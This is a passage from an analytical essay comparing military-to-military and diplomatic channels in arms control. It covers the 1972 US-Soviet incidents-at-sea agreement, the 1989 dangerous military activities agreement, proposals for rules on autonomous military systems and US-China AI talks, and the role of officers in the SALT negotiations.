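# Military-to-Military Channels in Arms Control and AI: What They Have Produced Compared with Diplomatic Channels

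## What military channels are and how to judge their results

A military-to-military channel is official contact between the armed forces or defence ministries of two or more states. It may be a yearly meeting of admirals, a working group on air safety or a telephone line between two headquarters. States use these channels to keep ships and aircraft from colliding, to warn each other of exercises and, occasionally, to work out limits on weapons. Foreign ministries and presidents deal with many of the same subjects, which in recent years have included artificial intelligence. It is hard to tell whether the choice of channel affects the results, partly because governments tend to call almost any meeting a success.

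### The channels and the people in them

A diplomatic channel runs through foreign ministries or through envoys who act for the head of government. A leader-level channel consists of direct dealings between heads of state or government, and their staffs' preparatory work. Sometimes another ministry, such as a treasury, takes the lead. For example, US officials proposed a US-China dialogue on AI incidents when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026 (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*).

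Alongside these official channels are unofficial ones. Track 2 dialogues bring together experts and former officials, including retired officers. A dialogue that serving officials also attend is called Track 1.5. Nobody in a Track 2 meeting can commit a government, so participants can raise subjects that their governments are not ready to discuss. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, describes discussions of this general kind, on subjects including loss of control over AI systems and the meaning of terms.

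Military channels can involve both uniformed officers and civilian defence officials, and it helps to distinguish the two. Officers command the forces or plan for them. Civilian officials, such as an American under secretary of defense, make policy for a minister. Officials in either group do not always have a direct counterpart abroad. China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) answers to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, and an American civilian may well meet with a Chinese general.

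Military and diplomatic roles also overlap. According to Defense One's *Building a Better Soldier-Diplomat* (2013), almost every US embassy has American officers serving as defence attachés, and nearly 100 State Department diplomats were then advising major US military commands. A three-star officer from the staff of the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the most senior American officer, regularly travelled with the Secretary of State. In War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, "military diplomacy" covers any non-violent military action meant to influence foreign decisions, including shows of force and disaster relief. That definition is too broad for comparing channels, since it would include a carrier sailing past a coast. The comparison needs a narrower definition, in which officials of different states talk to each other.

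### Rank, mandate and institution

Delegations vary independently in rank, mandate and institution. Rank, which reports of a meeting usually emphasise, is a delegate's place in the hierarchy at home. Mandate is what the delegation may discuss and agree to without asking its capital. Institution is the body that sent the delegate, such as a navy, a defence ministry or a foreign ministry.

In a hypothetical case, two navies meet to discuss how their ships should pass each other in a narrow strait. One sends a vice-admiral whose instructions allow him only to listen and report home. The other sends a commander, four grades lower, with written authority to accept any minimum passing distance above 500 metres and to settle on a common radio frequency. The commander could agree to terms that afternoon, but the meeting cannot produce a deal because both sides need a mandate and the narrower one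 sets the limit. The vice-admiral's rank is still useful because he can probably get his minister to read his report.

American rules make the same distinction. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5530.03* (2019), staff without authorisation may accept a draft text from a foreign government but may not begin negotiating over it, and they must tell the foreign side so. A negotiator who tentatively accepts something beyond the authorisation must make clear that it is not final. Authority also depends on the subject. A combatant commander, the officer who runs US forces in a region, can be authorised to conclude agreements on combined exercises. If an agreement could significantly affect defence relations with another government, including military-to-military ties, one of two civilian under secretaries or their designees must approve it first. Any agreement that binds under international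 law also needs State Department authorisation, so an American four-star officer cannot bind the country through the military channel alone. Officers who join a delegation whose chief holds authority from the Secretary of State work under that chief's instructions, so their presence is weak evidence that the channel is military.

Under international law, an official's power to bind a state depends partly on the office they hold. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) allows heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers to perform every act needed to conclude a treaty without producing "full powers", the document that names someone as a state's representative. Defence ministers are not on that list, but the International Court of Justice's judgment in *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2006) shows that this does not exclude them. Rwanda's justice minister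 had told a UN body that her country would soon withdraw its remaining reservations to human rights treaties, and Congo argued that her statement removed a reservation that kept the Court from hearing its case. Rwanda replied that a justice minister could not bind the state. The Court did not rule this out, holding that states increasingly authorise ministers with technical portfolios, and even certain officials, to bind them within their own field. It rejected Congo's argument because the minister had named no particular reservation and given no timetable, so her statement was at most a general declaration of intent. By the same reasoning, a defence minister with the right authority could bind a state on a military matter if the wording were precise.

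### A scale of results

Talks can end in very different things, and five of them are worth telling apart.

1. Contact: the two sides met or spoke.
2. Shared understanding: they came to read a term, a danger or each other's intentions in the same way, without promising anything.
3. Political commitment: they publicly undertook to do or not do something, with no legal obligation.
4. Binding agreement: they accepted obligations under international law, whether or not the text carries the name "treaty".
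5. Changed behaviour: forces or governments acted differently from how they would otherwise have acted.

The first four are results of the talks themselves, while the fifth, changed behaviour, comes afterwards. Any of the first four can lead to changed behaviour, but even a binding agreement may not.

Whether a text is a political commitment or a binding agreement depends mostly on what its drafters intended, which they signal through their choice of words. The United States told the UN's International Law Commission in a submission that it reserves "shall", "agree" and provisions on "entry into force" for texts that create legal obligations, and calls other texts "instruments" or "arrangements". The US regulation on the subject, in the eCFR (the online edition of federal rules), cites the final act of the Helsinki conference on European security as a document with only political or moral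 weight. In ordinary speech, "agreed" does not always imply a legal obligation. Washington and Beijing "agreed" in September 2026 to hold an AI dialogue, for example, but Lonergan treats it as voluntary and non-binding. Non-binding texts can still carry significant "moral and political incentives for compliance", according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements*.

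### Why "binding" and "effective" come apart

*Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala 2000) gives good reasons to value results short of a binding agreement. Compliance means that conduct matches a rule, while effectiveness means that the rule brought about a desired change in conduct. For most of their history, the international whaling treaties set catch quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch, so compliance looked nearly perfect even though the quotas changed conduct very little. Evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its figures.

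*How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* (Meyer 2014) sets out the four combinations of high or low compliance with high or low effectiveness. The whaling case combines high compliance with low effectiveness. So does Russia's case under the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, because the 1990 baseline predated the collapse of the Soviet economy and Russia had met its target before it ratified. Meyer worries more about low compliance with high effectiveness. A state may break a human rights treaty every year and still treat its people better than it would have without one. Judging effectiveness in this sense means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the treaty, which nobody can observe.

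Non-binding texts sometimes do better than binding ones, because governments that care about compliance weaken legal promises they might fail to keep. Raustiala found that North Sea states' non-binding commitments on marine pollution were far more ambitious than their binding ones, and fairly effective. Some later became law. But these commitments worked alongside regular reviews of performance, often at a high political level, and Raustiala suspected that non-binding texts suit liberal democracies best because such governments are used to outside scrutiny. Rival armed forces operate in very different conditions. The North Sea evidence shows that a non-binding text can change conduct, but it gives no reason to expect that one between Washington and Beijing will.

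Making an agreement binding does not guarantee that it will last, either. In 2023, Russia suspended New START, the binding 2010 treaty on American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons. The Security and Human Rights Monitor (2024) also lists the Vienna Document, a set of European confidence-building measures, as out of operation during the war in Ukraine.

### Confidence-building and arms control

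A confidence-building measure is a step, usually voluntary, that makes intentions or activities clearer without limiting weapons. Arms control means agreed limits on the number, type, testing or use of weapons. Scholars have no universal definition of arms control, and the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Introduction and basic concepts* adds a "behavioural" variety that works through norms of responsible conduct, but the basic difference is clear enough. Lonergan concludes that the 2026 US-China plans for an AI dialogue and an incident channel are confidence-building measures, because they would not restrain either country's AI and would include no verification or enforcement.

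Some measures described as confidence-building are arms control under the definitions above. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Military confidence building measures* lists hotlines, notice of exercises and visits by officers, all of which fit the definition of confidence-building. But it also lists "constraint" measures, including restrictions on the number and type of weapons in use and on where heavy weapons may stand. These count as arms control because they are limits. Whether a text limits weapons is separate from whether it is binding, since states can promise notification in a treaty or declare a limit in a press statement.

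### The arguments for and against using soldiers

The usual official case for military contacts is that they prevent accidents from turning into wars. Roll Call's *U.S. China Mil-to-Mil Ties Set to Reach Historic High* (2015) reported that American officials saw them as a way to build relationships and understanding that could prevent miscalculation, and to press Beijing to be more open. Those aims alone don't favour soldiers over diplomats. The case for soldiers rests on what they know and what they control. An officer who has stood watch on a destroyer knows how close another ship can come before it is dangerous and which signals a foreign crew will understand. Officers on both sides also share a professional interest in avoiding accidents, because their crews' lives are at risk. Finally, they command the forces concerned. Only armed forces can carry out much of the UN list, from notice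 of manoeuvres to procedures for incidents at sea, so officers can act on a promise more directly than a foreign ministry can.

Military channels have a narrow mandate, however. Officers can settle how two aircraft should pass each other, but seldom whether the aircraft should be there at all, which is often the main dispute. The same narrow scope that keeps these channels away from larger disputes may also help them last. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, argue from precedent that Washington and Beijing can keep a dialogue going when its scope stays narrow, its meetings are regular and both sides benefit. One of their models is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) of 1998, which set up regular US-China talks on safety at sea and in the air.

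Secrecy is another objection. The officers who know a weapon best have the most to hide about it, and outsiders may learn little of what they discuss. Department of Defense rules bar staff from discussing negotiations with journalists unless a senior public affairs official clears it first. American law reduces this secrecy somewhat by requiring the executive to send Congress any non-binding text likely to have a significant impact on foreign policy and, with some exceptions, to publish it, as the United States notes in its submission. These duties apply only to finished texts, so when talks produce none, the public has only the summaries each side chooses to release.

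Probably the strongest objection to military channels is that they can close in the weeks when a collision would be most dangerous. A government angry about an arms sale or a political visit can cancel a meeting of officers with few consequences and without breaking any treaty. Treaties can be suspended too, as New START was, but cancelling a meeting is a much smaller step, which makes it attractive as a signal.

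### The selection problem

Suppose two navies open talks in spring and have fewer near-collisions by autumn. The talks may have caused the drop. But the two governments may have opened talks because their leaders had already decided to reduce tensions, and that decision would have reached the captains even without talks. Social scientists call this problem selection. States choose when to talk and what to sign, and the reasons for those choices may also affect how they behave afterward.

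The problem is easiest to see in a field with good data. Under Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, states promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions. The political scientist Beth Simmons had found signatories up to 27% less likely to impose restrictions than non-signatories. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reexamined the data, which covered up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Among states that would later sign, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%, starting about four years before signature, and von Stein found that in those years they already behaved like signatories. After correcting for motives that can't be measured directly, such as political will, von Stein found that the legal commitment itself seemed to have little effect.

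Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005). They conceded that selection is a real problem but pointed out that a treaty can both screen and constrain, so evidence of screening does not disprove constraint. They also criticized the statistical method, which they thought relied on strong assumptions. The dispute leaves the size of the treaty's effect open, but the warning about before-and-after comparisons still applies.

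With military talks, the bias can run in either direction. A thaw in relations makes talks look more effective than they are. But a frightening accident can also push governments into talking, and the years after the talks may then look bad because relations were already bad. Von Stein's medical comparison applies here too: if only the sick choose to take a drug, its users will look less healthy than non-users, even if it works. Statistics can't correct for this in a single case, but the evidence for an agreement's effect is stronger if conduct changed after the agreement and not before it, if commanders issued new orders that cite it, or if the change lasted once relations soured again.

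Four questions follow for any set of talks, from the US-Soviet naval agreement of 1972 to the US-China AI dialogue of 2026:

1. Who sat at the table, by rank and by institution?
2. What authority did they have to discuss and to agree?
3. What did they agree, and where does it fall between mere contact and a binding agreement?
4. Did behaviour change, and is there reason to think it would not have changed anyway?

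## The 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea

On 25 May 1972, US Secretary of the Navy John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, commander of the Soviet Navy, signed an agreement in Moscow on how their ships and aircraft should behave when they met on the high seas. It is a binding confidence-building measure that has outlived the Soviet Union, and writers on military AI often take it as their model. It clearly worked in some respects, but it is less clear how much of that was due to the naval channel and how much to when the two governments used it.

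### From the air to the sea

In the first fifteen years of the Cold War, deadly encounters between American and Soviet forces happened mostly in the air. American aircraft flew along the Soviet border, and sometimes across it, to take photographs and locate radars, and Soviet fighters attacked them. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders, 2012) cites one count of more than 200 American airmen lost. Satellites later took over some of this work, while the Soviet Navy grew from a coastal force into an ocean-going one. Soviet intelligence trawlers harassed American ships, and in the second half of the 1960s Soviet warships began doing so too.

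Ships were a bigger worry than aircraft had been. Redden and Saunders point out that commanders have some time to think when a few planes are flying in a known place under constant direction from the ground. But a collision between ships from two large fleets could draw in others nearby faster than either government could control.

On 10 May 1967 a Soviet destroyer made repeated runs at the American destroyer USS *Walker* in the Sea of Japan. According to the Naval Historical Foundation, one observer counted fourteen approaches within 100 yards, two of them within fifty feet, before the ships collided. Another collision followed the next day. The damage was limited to dents and broken guardrails, but *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building* (Griffiths 2010) describes an alarming exchange afterwards. Gerald Ford, then leader of the House Republicans, said future orders to American captains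 should include the possible use of weapons. Gorshkov replied that it was not hard to imagine what would happen if warships started shooting whenever they collided.

### Eighteen days of talks

The State Department made the first move in 1968 by proposing talks on "safety of the sea" to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, according to McKinney's (2019) review of David Winkler's history *Incidents at Sea*. Moscow did not accept until November 1970. Redden and Saunders think fear of escalation probably did most to bring the two sides together. Détente also helped, as did the growth of the Soviets' own surveillance at sea, which left their ships as exposed to harassment as American ones. During the talks, a Soviet interpreter said privately that naval leaders worried about young officers who lacked the maturity or ship-handling skill to command.

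Warner, the civilian Under Secretary of the Navy, led the American side under a narrow mandate. Sonnenfeldt (1971), in *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks*, described the state of the talks to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, after a first round in Moscow in October 1971. The two chairmen had signed a text *ad referendum*, meaning subject to approval at home. It covered all the major American aims, partly because the Soviets had agreed to put off the questions that Warner's instructions did not let him discuss, chiefly encounters between aircraft. Warner expected the Soviets to withhold final approval until they got a concession on aircraft. He could not offer one on his own authority, so he asked for a government study. Sonnenfeldt recommended one, chaired by the Defense Department, with the State Department, the CIA and the Joint Chiefs taking part. The final text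 includes a rule on approaching aircraft, so Washington presumably widened the mandate for the second round.

That round took place in Washington in May 1972. Smith, in *Incidents-At-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, credits the speed of the talks, which took two sessions of nine days each, to naval staffs who focused on practical matters and avoided political attention. This probably explains the quick drafting, but the negotiators also had a deadline. The two governments announced Nixon's visit to Moscow in the same week as the first round, and the second ended days before he left, as the historian Moss notes in an essay for the U.S. Naval Institute. The agreement was one of nearly a dozen they signed at the summit. The State Department opened the talks, a civilian led the American delegation under presidential instructions, naval staffs worked out the rules, and the two leaders' plans determined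 the date. The channel was naval mainly in that the navies provided the expertise and, after 1972, maintained the agreement.

### The rules and what they left out

The Federation of American Scientists summarises the provisions. The most important ones are easy to picture from a ship's bridge:

- Ships take steps to avoid collision, keep out of the other side's formations and do not manoeuvre in heavy traffic. A ship that is watching another keeps a safe distance.
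- Ships manoeuvring near each other use accepted international signals, and they warn other vessels when submarines are exercising nearby.
- Nobody simulates an attack on the other side's ships, launches objects toward them or lights up their bridges.
- Aircraft commanders use the greatest caution and prudence in approaching ships and other aircraft, and do not perform aerobatics over ships.
- Each side gives notice, normally three to five days ahead, of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft.

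The agreement does not define "a safe distance" in numbers. The Soviets wanted fixed distances for encounters at sea and in the air. The US Navy refused, insisting on the ordinary rules of the road, and according to Moss an agreement was possible only because Moscow gave way, with a promise that the two sides could return to the issue. A fixed distance makes a violation easy to prove, but it also lets an aggressive captain know exactly how close he may come. A general standard covers more situations but leaves more to argue about afterwards. In 2016 the chairman of the Russian parliament's defence committee, a former commander of the Black Sea Fleet, was still complaining that the agreement specified no distances. That April two Russian attack aircraft made several low passes over the destroyer USS *Donald Cook* in the Baltic.

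Submarines were the other large gap. At American insistence, Smith notes, the text has no rules for one submarine meeting another.

Two provisions deal with what happens after an incident. Each navy sends its complaints through the naval attachés in the two capitals, and delegations meet every year to review how the rules are working. McKinney reports that Winkler considers these provisions essential to the agreement's durability. Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel led the Americans at the first review, in Washington in May 1973. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) reports that he told his delegation to avoid posturing, to take no interest in Soviet secrets and to admit to themselves that the Russians might be right. The meeting led to a protocol in which each side promised not to simulate attacks on the other's nonmilitary ships.

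State Department officials attended reviews as advisers. After a meeting about a serious incident, one said the frankness of the naval officers had "utterly amazed" him compared with normal dealings between the two countries. Griffiths, who quotes him, concludes that such talks work best when naval officers lead and diplomats advise.

### Counting the incidents

Nearly every account of the agreement claims that incidents fell. Winkler writes that they "dropped off substantially" in the first decade. The Federation of American Scientists quotes John Lehman, Secretary of the Navy under Ronald Reagan, as saying in 1985 that their frequency was "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. Neither Winkler nor Lehman gives a figure for the decline.

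The best available numbers come from the chronology in Winkler's history, and they show a smaller improvement than has been claimed. Bogart (2018), in *Book Review*, counts some 250 hostile encounters between 1945 and 1972 and more than 300 reportable incidents since then. That is about nine a year before the agreement and seven a year from then until 2016, where the book ends. But the two totals aren't directly comparable. The first includes many air clashes of the 1950s, some of them with Soviet allies, and the second includes incidents with China, which never joined the agreement. A yearly review also gives both navies a reason to record close passes that they might once have ignored, so the later count could be higher even if conduct had improved. The chronology also rests almost entirely on American material. McKinney faults Winkler for using virtually no Russian sources, which leaves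 open whether Soviet officers thought the Americans were usually to blame.

Choosing a starting point is also difficult. Incidents had already fallen in late 1968 and 1969 without an agreement, which Redden and Saunders attribute partly to American expressions of concern. They rose again in 1970, when more than 200 Soviet vessels took part in a single exercise. A comparison that starts in 1970 will make the agreement look more effective than one that starts in 1969. Détente would probably have reduced incidents somewhat even without the agreement.

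Better evidence comes from particular practices that changed after one navy complained. In 1983 Lehman told reporters that when some kind of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped". He added that the Soviets had objected to the way American fighters joined up on their bombers, and that the US Navy had changed its procedures. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) reports both remarks. Lehman was not a neutral witness, but he described concessions by both sides, and a general thaw in relations does not easily explain changed procedures.

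Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, goes further and concludes that the navy-to-navy channel changed the two navies' behaviour more than conventional diplomacy had. This is plausible but a little unfair to the diplomats. Their notes and UN complaints of the 1940s and 1950s mostly concerned spy flights near or inside Soviet airspace, which Moscow regarded as an attack on its sovereignty. The admirals dealt with ships on the high seas, where each side accepted the other's right to operate.

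Zhang's *Beyond Competition* is more sceptical. It uses US government records to argue that each government wanted fewer incidents only in a way that suited its other strategic and tactical aims, and that the agreement merely changed the form of the confrontation. The American position on distances and submarines fits that reading. But it was still worthwhile to have the two sides lodge complaints instead of ramming each other's ships, and this was roughly what the negotiators had wanted.

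### The reviews in bad years

The agreement survived the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, which Winkler's dissertation calls its first major test. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 put more strain on the reviews. In April 1980 the USS *Harlan County* went to observe Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea, and the United States counted six Soviet violations in eight days, then two more incidents. The Chief of Naval Operations considered postponing the next review, due in Moscow on 12 May. Civilian officials in the Pentagon had already been considering postponing it or moving it to a neutral city.

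A Pentagon lawyer, M. J. Cifrino, talked them out of postponing the review. He argued that the Soviets could treat a postponement as a breach and demand to renegotiate the whole agreement, and that the review was the proper place to complain about the *Harlan County*. The delegation was in Moscow two weeks later, where it showed its displeasure by declining the lavish outings that had become customary. Its hosts kept pointing out that it was not the Soviet Navy that had invaded Afghanistan. The outings at the following reviews were just as modest. The Soviet visitors had toured New York and Newport in 1979, but in 1981 they visited the Smithsonian and a home and garden centre in Virginia. Winkler still describes the talks of 1981 to 1983 as cordial.

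The episode is relevant to the objection that military talks are easy to cancel. The 1972 agreement was binding and required the two sides to meet, so cancelling carried a legal risk as well as a diplomatic one, and officials who wanted to punish Moscow found a less risky way to do it. The US-China MMCA also provides for meetings but lacks the 1972 agreement's detailed rules.

In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, KAL 007, and Soviet ships then harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for wreckage. The United States protested using the procedure in the agreement. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, recalled telling the Soviets to "cut it out", and they did. The Soviets were conciliatory at the 1984 review. Captain Edward Melanson, a member of the American delegation, thought this was because the Soviet Navy valued a tie with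 the US Navy that set it apart from the other Soviet services. Winkler reports these recollections, all of which come from Americans. If Melanson was right, the channel lasted partly because the Soviet Navy had its own interest in keeping it.

In 1985, Soviet troops killed a US Army major, Arthur Nicholson, while he was on duty in East Germany. Four years later, The Christian Science Monitor's *Warriors as Diplomats* recalled this as one of the "darker days". *Cold War at sea* reports that as such events accumulated, the naval agreement became the only direct contact between the two armed forces, and that officers also used it to raise other matters.

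The reviews have continued since the Soviet Union dissolved, though with gaps, some lasting several years. American and Russian delegations met in Moscow in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). An article for the U.S. Naval Institute described the accord as still in place in December 2023, nearly two years into Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine.

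### Ramming on purpose: the Black Sea, 1988

In February 1988 two American warships sailed through Soviet territorial waters off Crimea to assert the right of innocent passage, which lets foreign ships cross a state's coastal waters if they do no harm. Two Soviet warships deliberately rammed them. The 1972 agreement could not prevent this because it covered only the high seas and addressed accidents and bad seamanship, whereas the crews on both sides were following their governments' orders.

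The agreement did give the two sides a place to talk afterwards. At that summer's review, a Soviet admiral called such operations needlessly provocative. McKinney writes that Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, who led the American side, agreed and later recommended that the United States back off. In September 1989, at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, the two governments published a shared interpretation of the law on innocent passage. The Soviet Union accepted the right, and the United States implicitly accepted that it no longer needed to demonstrate it so provocatively.

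The naval channel made a useful contribution, since an admiral's candour helped the governments reach a political settlement, but it was less of a triumph than Griffiths suggests. The dispute was about where ships could go, which neither delegation had a mandate to settle. The governments took over a year to settle it, at a time when the Cold War was ending anyway.

### The general staffs try it: 1989

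The 1989 Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities extended the idea to all the armed forces. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and General Mikhail Moiseyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, signed it in Moscow on 12 June. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets to Sign Accord* reports that a joint task force had worked on it for several months. *Reducing the Risk of Dangerous Military Activities*, from the Stanford research centre CISAC, describes it as the first case in which military officers headed the negotiations. By that standard, the 1989 agreement is a clearer test of what military officers can agree on than the 1972 agreement, because Warner chaired the 1972 talks.

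The agreement on preventing dangerous military activities covers troops who stray across a border, lasers that could injure people or damage equipment, interference in areas that the two sides have marked for special caution, and disruption of command networks. If one side is told of interference with command networks and finds that it is the cause, its personnel must take "expeditious measures" to stop it (European Leadership Network, *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex*, 2016). The agreement is binding, though it needed no vote in the US Senate, and Moscow registered it with the United Nations (United Nations Treaty Series, *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities*, 1990).

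The Los Angeles Times' *Pact on Accidental Clashes OKd* reported that officials on both sides said the agreement applied only to unintentional acts and would not cover a case like the Korean airliner. The White House said that the agreement was no substitute for arms control talks. Talks on strategic weapons took place separately, in the SALT and START negotiations.

The 1989 US-Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities is weak evidence about how such agreements affect behaviour. It took effect on 1 January 1990, less than two years before the Soviet Union dissolved, so it was never tested in a period as tense as 1980 or 1983. Relations were also warming before the task force met, which makes it hard to separate the agreement's effects from those of better relations. The agreement does show that officers can produce a detailed, binding text themselves once their political leaders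 want one.

### An incidents agreement for autonomous systems

In a 2021 report for the Washington think tank CNAS, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "International Autonomous Incidents Agreement," which would set rules for encounters involving military systems that can act without a human directing each move. The report also cites the 1972 agreement as a case of rivals cooperating to avoid miscalculation. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study whether such an agreement is feasible. At the workshop that followed, one participant guessed that the people in the room had spent more hours on the subject that day than anyone had in all the years before. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* has since proposed the agreement again.

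Russia Matters' *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* summarises the case for acting soon, which is that military autonomy is mature enough to matter but not yet settled in form, so rules could still shape it. Soviet admirals negotiated partly because they didn't trust their own inexperienced captains, and commanders today have a similar motive. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) notes that most of today's forces have little experience with uncrewed systems and so face new risks of accident and miscalculation. A commander who cannot fully predict what his own drone will do has a reason to want rules whether or not he trusts the other side.

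Three features of the naval case did much of the work, though, and they transfer unevenly.

Incidents at sea were visible. Sailors on the *Walker* could count the Soviet destroyer's approaches and estimate the distance. Encounters with uncrewed boats and aircraft are visible too, and may be easier to document, since radar, satellite positioning and cheap cameras record them more exactly than a lookout could. But if software inside a headquarters misreads a radar picture and recommends an alert, the other side may see only the alert. Even a recording of a drone does not show whether someone ordered its actions, a sensor failed or the software worked as designed. This matters because the yearly review depended on explanations. An admiral could say that a captain had been reckless and would get new orders. A government that blames its software may have to reveal how the software works to be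 believed. The agreement's lack of rules on submarine encounters is a discouraging precedent, because submarines were the craft whose movements the two navies most wanted to hide.

The craft also had to be attributable, and warships nearly always were. It was enough to know which state a ship belonged to. The US Navy misnamed the Soviet destroyer that hit the *Walker*, as the Australian Naval Institute's *The 1967 Walker–Besslednyi Collision* has shown, but nobody doubted that it was Soviet. A large uncrewed ship will usually be as easy to attribute. A small drone without markings may not be, especially where several states and armed groups fly similar models. According to *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an agreement's feasibility depends partly on how many countries it needs, whether they are clear about the restraint they want, and whether they can comply and verify compliance.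 The 1972 agreement needed only two countries, and Griffiths notes that eleven more later made their own versions with Moscow, so a series of bilateral deals may be more realistic than the single international text that the proposal's name implies.

Shared seamanship is the hardest of the three to reproduce. By 1972 sailors of all nations had followed common collision rules for about a century, and both navies could rely on words like "caution" and "prudence" because their officers meant much the same by them. Engineers who build autonomous systems in rival states share no such tradition, and a machine can follow "prudence" only once someone has turned it into numbers. Software handles fixed distance limits well, though the US Navy rejected them on behalf of its captains, and Moss already thinks that modern instruments make them practical for crewed ships and aircraft. But an opponent who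 learns that a drone always turns away at 500 metres can force it to go wherever they like.

Losing a drone also gives a government less reason to retaliate than losing sailors does, but this makes ramming or capturing a drone more tempting. I don't think anyone can yet say which effect is larger. Scenario exercises described in War on the Rocks suggest that confidence-building measures may fail in a full-blown crisis, and that uncrewed systems could then have a steadying effect.

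A first agreement would therefore have the best chance if it covered physical encounters between identifiable uncrewed ships and aircraft, set the distances they must keep, and required each craft to signal that nobody is aboard. The yearly meeting is the part of the 1972 model that needs the least adaptation. Officers could use it to go through the recordings of each encounter, but they would need software engineers with them who are allowed to answer at least some of the other side's questions.

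## Soldiers in the SALT and START negotiations

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two binding agreements on nuclear weapons at the Moscow summit of May 1972, which also produced the agreement on incidents at sea. Both came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which had opened in Helsinki in November 1969. Officers sat on both delegations, but a diplomat led one and a civilian arms control official led the other, and the two governments settled several of the hardest points without the delegations. SALT and the later START talks are therefore better evidence of what officers can add to arms control when politicians direct it than of what a military channel like the naval reviews can produce.

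### What the agreements limited

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty let each side use interceptor missiles to defend its capital and one missile field. In 1974 the two governments cut this to one site each. The Interim Agreement froze long-range missile launchers for five years, at roughly 1,600 on land for the Soviet Union and 1,054 for the United States, with separate ceilings for submarines. According to a Defense Department history, the Soviet build-up had alarmed American officials. The freeze stopped one part of it but did not limit warheads. Both sides kept fitting missiles with several independently aimed warheads, known as MIRVs, so their arsenals grew without breaking the agreement.

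START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, did require cuts. George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in July 1991. It allowed each side 1,600 long-range missiles and heavy bombers and 6,000 warheads, counted under the treaty's rules, and it gave inspectors access to bases. Both sides had met the limits by the end of 2001. It is hard to say how much of the reduction the treaty caused, since Russia could not have afforded to keep the whole Soviet arsenal anyway.

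### The American delegation

Nixon appointed five delegates to the SALT talks, according to the oral history *Ambassador Raymond L. Garthoff* (Garthoff, 1998). Gerard Smith, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, led them. Paul Nitze represented the Defense Department, a career ambassador represented the State Department, and Lieutenant General Royal Allison of the Air Force represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The fifth delegate, the physicist Harold Brown, did not represent an agency. Garthoff, a State Department specialist on Soviet forces, was the delegation's executive secretary.

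Royal Allison had an unusually strong role for an officer. In the WGBH interview *Strategic Arms Limitation*, he explains that he was a full delegate rather than an adviser to the Pentagon's civilian representative because the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had held a full vote on the committee that prepared the American position. The Chiefs collectively approved the positions he took. They had come to accept limits slowly, after a long series of studies, and partly because spending on more long-range missiles would probably have reduced funding for conventional forces.

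The Chiefs' participation in SALT I affected what the agreement left out at least as much as what it contained. They compromised on missile defence, where they first had six to eight sites in mind, then four, and Royal Allison accepted the final limit of two "not joyfully". They did not compromise on MIRVs, because they thought nobody could verify a limit and were counting on the extra warheads to cover their targets without a large building programme. Garthoff, in an interview held by the National Security Archive, calls the lack of a MIRV limit an important failure of SALT I and says nobody made a serious enough attempt at one.

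Officers also missed much of the bargaining. The two sides explored new positions in informal talks, and Garthoff conducted most of these, usually with a colleague from the State Department or the arms control agency. He reported on them to all five delegates, but he remembers that the Pentagon's civilian and military staff felt excluded and resented it.

### Ogarkov and the missile data

Vladimir Semenov, a deputy foreign minister, led the Soviet side. Colonel-General Nikolai Ogarkov was the senior officer with him, and Royal Allison soon concluded that Ogarkov spoke for both the General Staff and the defence minister. Semenov avoided exploratory talks with Smith and left them to two subordinates. According to Garthoff, he did this because he did not know the subject very well and because Moscow could always disown what a subordinate had said.

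In one formal session Semenov, the Soviet chairman, became confused about whether the American Minuteman or the Soviet SS-9 was the larger missile. The SS-9 was far larger. Ogarkov broke with Soviet protocol and corrected him, then asked a senior American delegate to stop being so specific about Soviet hardware, because "such matters need not concern our civilian colleagues". This account comes from *Cold Dawn and the Mind of Kissinger* by the political scientist Graham Allison (1974), who was not on the delegation. Royal Allison, who discusses Ogarkov at length in his interview, does not mention the request, so the exact words are uncertain.

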